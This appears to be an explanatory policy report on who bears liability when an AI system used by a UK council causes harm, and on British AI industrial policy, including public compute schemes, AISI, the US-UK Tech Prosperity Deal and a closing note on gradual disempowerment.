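The resident would probably claim against the council first. An AI system is not a legal person, so the council cannot transfer liability to it. To succeed in negligence, the resident must prove that the council owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury and the harm was foreseeable. Letting software rank safety reports without any human check would help to prove that the council failed to take reasonable care.

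Even a careful council might have to pay. An organisation with a "non-delegable duty" remains responsible for someone's safety even if it gives the work to others. An NHS trust could be liable for a faulty diagnostic tool even after taking every reasonable step, according to *AI liability*, a summary of the statement by the law firm A&O Shearman. A court would have to decide whether the council owed the resident such a duty.

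If the council pays, it can try to recover the money from the application firm, and how much it gets back depends mainly on their contract. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) explains that suppliers typically provide such software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy unless the customer negotiates hard. Bristows' *The Roadmap episode 29* (2025), which compares AI providers' terms, lists three that capped liability at 12 months' fees and one that capped it at €10,000. If this council pays £20,000 a year in fees and its contract has a 12-month cap, it can recover at most £20,000 under the contract and bears the other £40,000. It could also ask a court to order the firm to contribute, but only if the firm was liable to the resident, and the contract might rule out such a claim.

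The application firm has the same difficulty with the model developer. A&O Shearman call firms in this position the "squeezed middle", because they may owe their customers money that they cannot recover from their own supplier.

The resident could instead sue the companies directly. The application firm might owe them a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, that council staff would struggle to notice them, and that they could cause injury. A claim against the model developer would be much harder, because foundation models have so many uses that the resident may be unable to show that the developer should have foreseen this one. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not help much either. It makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but it generally covers AI only inside a physical product such as a robot.

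If the fault lay in the model, the council would probably bear most of the loss, and the developer might pay nothing even though it was the only company able to correct the fault. If the council had taken reasonable care and owed no non-delegable duty, the resident might bear the loss alone. Some arguments favour protecting the developer, though they are much weaker where it knew of a fault and kept it from its customers. The developer had never heard of the handrail, whereas the council chose to rely on the system and could have asked someone to read the reports. Making developers pay for every use of their models might also lead them to raise prices or withhold models from Britain.

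### Can existing law adapt?

Lavy and colleagues conclude that the common law, which judges develop case by case, can deal with harm from AI. The law of negligence has adapted to new technologies before, and judges have ways of handling gaps in the evidence. If a company failed to keep records of what its system did, a court may draw conclusions in the injured person's favour. In an asbestos case where nobody could prove which employer's negligence had caused a worker's cancer, judges accepted proof that each had materially increased the risk. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the final statement also discusses a more general rule for harm with several causes, under which a company's material contribution to the damage may be enough.

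Developers can still face claims under this approach. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the drafters thought it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm caused by an AI system acting autonomously, unless that kind of act was unforeseeable. Developers and deployers may therefore face more liability as companies sell agents that work with less supervision.

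This is a strong reply to the claim that AI operates in a legal vacuum, but a weaker one to the Institute, whose concern is who bears the loss and whether an ordinary person can afford to sue. The drafters used the Institute's list of the parties in a supply chain, but they were describing the law and did not propose reforms. Courts have decided very few AI cases that could test their predictions. A judge could apply the law of negligence correctly in the handrail case and still leave the council paying for a fault it could not have found.

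The EU has gone further on defective products. Its revised rules extend liability without fault to software and AI systems, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026). But it dropped a separate directive on AI liability, so the question isn't fully settled there either. In England, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review whether the 1987 Act should cover pure software.

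### What the human rights committee concluded

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, which often have less money and less ability to identify risks or prevent harm. The committee wanted the duty to prevent harm to fall on those best able to prevent it, a principle also in the Institute's strategy.

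Birtwistle had made a similar argument to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025. He said that very few rules apply to developing, hosting, selling or buying AI outside safety-critical fields such as medicine, and that deployers cannot check a large model for bias themselves. He wanted obligations on companies further up the supply chain and thought Parliament would probably need to "tweak the liability rules" to give them a reason to manage risk after sale. The committee received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions, so its agreement with the Institute does not show that the Institute persuaded it.

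In its reply to the Lords inquiry into language models, the government had already reported early findings that gaps in the law made it hard to hold developers to account, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI adoption linked to risk understanding and regulation*. The government added that business users might be taking on risks they did not fully understand, and that this could discourage them from adopting AI. Unclear liability can therefore slow the growth that ministers want.

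The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses, and the government had until mid-November to respond. The call for a new regulator goes beyond what Davies sought in 2023. Extending the 1987 Act to software would be a smaller reform, but it might do more for the resident with the broken handrail. They could then claim against a producer without proving negligence, though they would still have to show that the system was defective and caused the injury.

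## Industrial policy: dependence on large technology companies and public alternatives

Even with better liability rules, the council with the faulty repairs system would depend on a model owned by a large developer, probably an American one. Davies has written about this kind of dependence under their own name more often than about any other subject. They think British governments spent years trying to expand the AI sector without deciding what they wanted from it.

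### A Lost Decade?

Davies set out this view in *A Lost Decade?*, which the AI Now Institute published in March 2024. The essay opens with Google's purchase of DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. Politicians hardly noticed the sale, and DeepMind came up only once in Parliament that year, in a House of Lords debate on research funding in general. In 2018 the investor Ian Hogarth asked whether the government should have blocked the sale, and predicted an "AI arms race" between countries.

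Davies divides the policy of the Conservative-led governments after 2010 into four periods:

- **Before 2016:** ministers treated AI as a small part of the digital economy. They cut public investment and supported technology firms mainly through tax reliefs.
- **2016 to 2019:** Theresa May's government made AI one of four "grand challenges" in its industrial strategy, but let the Japanese company SoftBank buy the chip designer ARM.
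- **2020 to 2023:** ministers published national strategies for data and AI and set up new teams to carry them out, with little money.
- **2023:** Rishi Sunak's government turned to AI safety.

UK growth plans and economic strategies have rarely lasted. Davies cites a count by the Institute for Public Policy Research of 11 since 2010, under nine business secretaries and seven chancellors.

The essay's figures come from press reports of March 2023 and are now out of date. Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers was 7.2%, but only 1.9% without DeepMind. Britain had 1.4% of the world's computing capacity and ranked tenth, down from third in 2005. The citation figures show how much Britain's research standing depended on one American-owned company, but not that American ownership did any harm. DeepMind stayed in London and gave access to compute as a reason for selling, so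 blocking the sale might have left Britain with a weaker company. Davies partly concedes this, doubting that DeepMind was ever truly independent of American investors.

They mainly object to treating AI as a race. Ministers who think they are in one focus on how fast AI is growing, measured by start-ups and private investment, and don't ask what it is for because they assume growth will bring new medicines and higher productivity. Davies wanted ministers to choose the public benefits first, then use assets such as NHS data to steer companies towards those benefits. Governments had hardly used their stronger tools, such as strict regulation, blocking takeovers and buying public stakes in important firms.

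Davies's models were the US Inflation Reduction Act and the EU's Net-Zero Industry Act, which direct private investment towards cutting emissions. Officials can measure progress towards that target, but AI has no equivalent measure, as Smakman and Davies acknowledged later that year in *New rules?*. Davies, a former Labour adviser, hoped that a Labour government would take a more active role. He mentioned climate action and drug discovery as possible aims, but did not say how ministers should choose between them.

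### The warning about AISI

In the same essay, Davies warned that AISI risked becoming a provider of "voluntary services to large incumbent companies". Shearer and Davies repeated the point in *Code Dependency*, where they referred to free services and "free PR". They also praised AISI for building expertise quickly and supporting research on systemic safety.

The warning is plausible, because a developer can have public employees test its model and then mention the tests in its publicity. But without AISI, officials would know little beyond what companies chose to tell them, a problem Davies complained about in 2023. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) also credits AISI with giving Britain "international standing that capital cannot buy". AISI would look much less like a free service if Parliament gave it a right of access to models, as MPs on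 the Commons business committee now suggest.

### Public compute

Davies's most detailed proposals concern computing power. In *The role of public compute* (April 2024), Davies, Shearer and Lawrence argued that public spending on compute would benefit the public only as part of wider policies to reshape the market. If a government buys AI chips and lends them to a start-up, for example, most of the money goes to Nvidia, the dominant chip company. If Google later buys the start-up, Google gets the results. Davies and Vipra call this problem "value capture".

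In their November 2024 briefing, Davies and Vipra found that governments had not settled on one approach. Chinese cities give AI start-ups vouchers worth 40 to 50% of their computing costs, partly because American export controls have made advanced chips scarce. European countries pool their money to buy supercomputers. Three months later, in *Computing Commons*, Davies and Vipra sorted the schemes into four types.

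| Type | What the government pays for | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | Large machines for many kinds of research | US Department of Energy supercomputers | Spreading money too thinly |
| AI-focused | Machines designed for AI work | UK AI Research Resource | Strengthening dominant companies |
| Decentralised | A network of smaller centres, public or private | China's municipal data centres | May not work on a national scale |
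| Market-based | Vouchers or subsidies for commercial services | IndiaAI mission | Subsidising existing suppliers |

Vouchers let a government help researchers without choosing the hardware itself. They do not reduce dependence on large technology companies, because the researchers still rent hardware from them.

Academics are the main users of most schemes. The EU's supercomputing programme reserves half its capacity for researchers based in the EU and lets member states allocate the rest, while Saudi Arabia subsidises only start-ups registered there. Davies and Vipra's interviewees said the typical researcher or start-up needs a small group of chips and some help with the software, not a giant machine.

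Conditions on users are usually light. The most common are publishing results openly or using a particular licence, and few governments ask for shares or a cut of the profits. Davies and Vipra suggested that users might have to publish their findings and share the models they train, but could still sell products based on them. They wanted independent bodies to allocate computing time, so that large companies could not lobby for it. They also wanted competition authorities to consider making dominant firms give fair access to essential technology, such as the software that Nvidia's chips need. They accepted that strict conditions could put people off. This is a serious limit, because a start-up that dislikes the terms can rent from Amazon instead.

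The National AI Research Resource, an American pilot scheme meant to "democratise" AI research, shows how hard it is to keep large companies out. The federal government put in $30 million and private companies $80 million, nearly three-quarters of the total. Companies often contribute to such schemes with hardware or credit for their own cloud services. This gives researchers far more than the public money could buy, but some may come to depend on a company's systems and have to pay for them when the credit runs out.

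Britain's policy on public supercomputers has been inconsistent. ARCHER2, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh, uses only conventional processors, which suit AI poorly. Some interviewees now see it as the "wrong bet". The government then shelved a much faster machine, estimated to cost £900 million over five to six years, before promising new investment in January 2025. Davies and Vipra recommended ten-year budgets that leave officials free to change what they buy.

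*Computing Commons* is a good guide to how governments design these schemes. It is much weaker on results, because Davies and Vipra did not measure whether any scheme had produced more independent research or reduced the power of large companies. Several of their interviewees run public computing programmes, so they know the practical problems well but have an interest in seeing more such programmes.

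### The government's case for American investment

Labour published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. Matt Clifford, who had helped found AISI under Sunak, led the work. The plan aimed to build up compute, data and skills, to spread AI through public services and business, and to support "homegrown" AI companies. Ministers developed the first aim in the *UK Compute Roadmap*, where they argued that countries able to "deliver and direct" compute would shape AI and not just consume it. They planned to attract private money through AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres. techUK welcomed the prospect of compute in Britain that was "not just rented from abroad".

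The case for foreign money rests mostly on its scale, which no likely British budget could match. The Week's *Is the UK government getting too close to Big Tech?* quotes the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who says that the US owns about 75% of the world's AI supercomputers and that Britain has 3% of world compute capacity. Microsoft pledged £22 billion of investment in September 2025, according to RUSI's *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*. That is about 24 times the estimated cost of the supercomputer the government had shelved, and 20 times the £1.1 billion package for AI hardware that Koopman (2026) reported in June in *Labour bets £1.1bn on Britain's AI chip race*.

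Shearer and Davies replied to the Action Plan in *Code Dependency*. They probably finished it in or soon after February 2025, since the latest source in their notes dates from 28 January.

Shearer and Davies welcomed the government's willingness to intervene, but objected that its plan would change where AI companies are based without changing how they behave. They argued that a British champion would chase market share as OpenAI does, and that Google or Meta might eventually buy it. They gave the example of Babylon Health, which offered online medical appointments and an AI chatbot. Babylon exaggerated what its AI could do to attract investors. It told the NHS that many patients would use the chatbot and not need a GP, but the savings never came and the company collapsed. Shearer and Davies wanted the government to ask companies that use public computing and data for something in return,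 such as ownership stakes, shared datasets or open models.

Location probably matters more than they allow, because British courts and tax officials can deal more easily with a company based in Britain than with one in California. But a data centre in a Growth Zone still belongs to whoever built it, so if Microsoft builds one, British firms that use it will be renting from an American company. Britain, with 3% of the world's compute, also can't demand much from companies that could build elsewhere. The conditions would work best where Britain has something scarce to offer, and NHS data is a better candidate than land for a data centre.

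### The US-UK technology deal

Britain and the US signed the Tech Prosperity Deal in September 2025, during Donald Trump's state visit. It was a memorandum on nuclear energy, quantum technology and AI that created no legal obligations, as the French Treasury pointed out. The two governments hoped to export "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models", according to Hogan Lovells' *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025). Alongside the deal, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and other companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain, mostly in AI infrastructure.

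Davies responded in the Guardian on 19 September with *The UK’s £31bn tech deal with the US might sound great* (Davies, 2025). Davies accepted that Britain could not take part in the most advanced AI development without American investment, but wrote that the companies were "not charities" and that nobody had said what they would get in return. Davies asked what people in places such as Blyth, in Northumberland, would gain for giving up land and electricity capacity, since data centres in the US had raised energy bills and created few jobs. Davies also feared that American companies would take the most profitable parts of the market and leave British firms to compete for the rest.

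One of Davies's criticisms, that the deal seemed designed to bring in investment rather than advance goals such as AI safety, was too harsh. According to the Direction générale du Trésor, the deal included a partnership on AI safety involving AISI and plans for shared datasets for health research.

The deal soon ran into trouble because the two governments disagreed about food standards, online safety rules and Britain's digital services tax, a 2% charge on the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. Talks had restarted by February 2026. In October, Kirkwood (2026) reported in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that the tax and the online safety rules were still holding up agreement, and that companies had abandoned some of their pledges.

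Days before Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in the summer of 2026, British diplomats tried to reassure American officials that he would not target US technology firms, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). After the US threatened 100% tariffs in August, Britain signalled that it might reconsider its digital services tax, according to Ventura's *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (2026). The two countries continued to cooperate in defence, where they are building an AI partnership, according to Stan's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026).

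Davies was right to expect demands for concessions, although the clearest have come from the US government rather than the companies. Britain has not made those concessions so far. It has kept the tax, and in June 2026 it banned under-16s from social media despite American pressure, as Chatham House notes.

The abandoned pledges weaken the government's case more than Davies's, because they show that investors can withdraw capital Britain cannot replace. They also make it less likely that American investment will crowd out British firms. *'Resilience or reliance'* (Koopman, 2026) reports that in September British technology executives asked for more than £20 billion of public money for "sovereign" AI infrastructure. Microsoft alone had pledged close to that amount a year earlier.

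### Could Britain be a "fast follower"?

In both *Code Dependency* and the Guardian, Davies proposed that Britain become a "fast follower". It would let others pay for the most advanced research, see which innovations proved valuable and find cheaper ways to reproduce them. The example was DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model came close to the best American systems in January 2025, apparently with much less compute. Davies also thought that older models, which cost less to buy and run, could still do a lot for public services.

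This has held up well as advice on using AI. DeepSeek's model was open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the model's internal numerical values so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. That delay hardly matters to a council sorting letters or summarising case files, but it matters much more in cyber defence, where an attacker may have the newer model.

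Open models also offer some protection against being cut off, because nobody can switch off a model that Britain has already downloaded and runs on its own machines. In 2026 the US government temporarily limited access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, apparently at the White House's sole discretion, according to Chatham House.

Davies did mean that Britain should do some of the work of building such models itself, but the best open-weight models are Chinese. DeepSeek's success shows that a company with strong engineers and a large supply of chips can catch up cheaply, but no British developer has done the same. Until one does, following mostly means relying on Chinese companies, which may stop publishing their models. Chatham House advises Britain not to try to out-build the US or China, but to have enough computing capacity at home to run AI for critical purposes, with any surplus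 going to start-ups, universities and projects shared with other middle-sized powers. This is close to what Davies proposed, and Britain might be able to afford it.

### Which doubts have aged badly

In early 2025, Shearer and Davies wrote at length about people who doubted that AI would ever be very useful. They quoted a Goldman Sachs executive who said in 2024 that nobody had found a "truly transformative" application for generative AI. That view is no longer reasonable, because AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics.

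They also reported the view that the fall in technology shares after DeepSeek's release had burst the AI bubble. Eight months later, American companies were promising £31 billion for Britain alone. It is still unclear whether investors will earn their money back, because a technology can be very useful even if the companies that sell it lose money.

Davies's doubts about public services have held up better. In the Guardian, they described several promises as "ill-defined and poorly evidenced", including the claim that millions of patients could receive life-saving treatment faster. Progress in software and mathematics does not show that hospitals will treat people sooner, because treatment times also depend on staff, beds and records.

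The main argument of *Code Dependency* applies even if AI proves useful. After describing the doubts, Shearer and Davies assumed that the companies' vision would come true and asked who would control the result. They expected AI to divide jobs into smaller pieces and move decisions away from workers, rather than cause mass unemployment in a single wave. More capable AI makes the question of control more urgent, but Britain would also lose more by going without the best models.

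### Gradual disempowerment

Davies is now studying a broader version of that question in their doctoral thesis. Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out the idea of gradual disempowerment in a 2025 paper of that name. Governments need people to pay taxes and staff public services, and companies need workers and customers, so both have practical reasons to consider what people want. If AI takes over more of that work, those reasons weaken. People could gradually lose influence without any AI system seizing power or anyone planning it.

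On their LSE page, Davies describes the danger as a weaker connection between human interests and the large systems that coordinate society, such as markets and democratic institutions.
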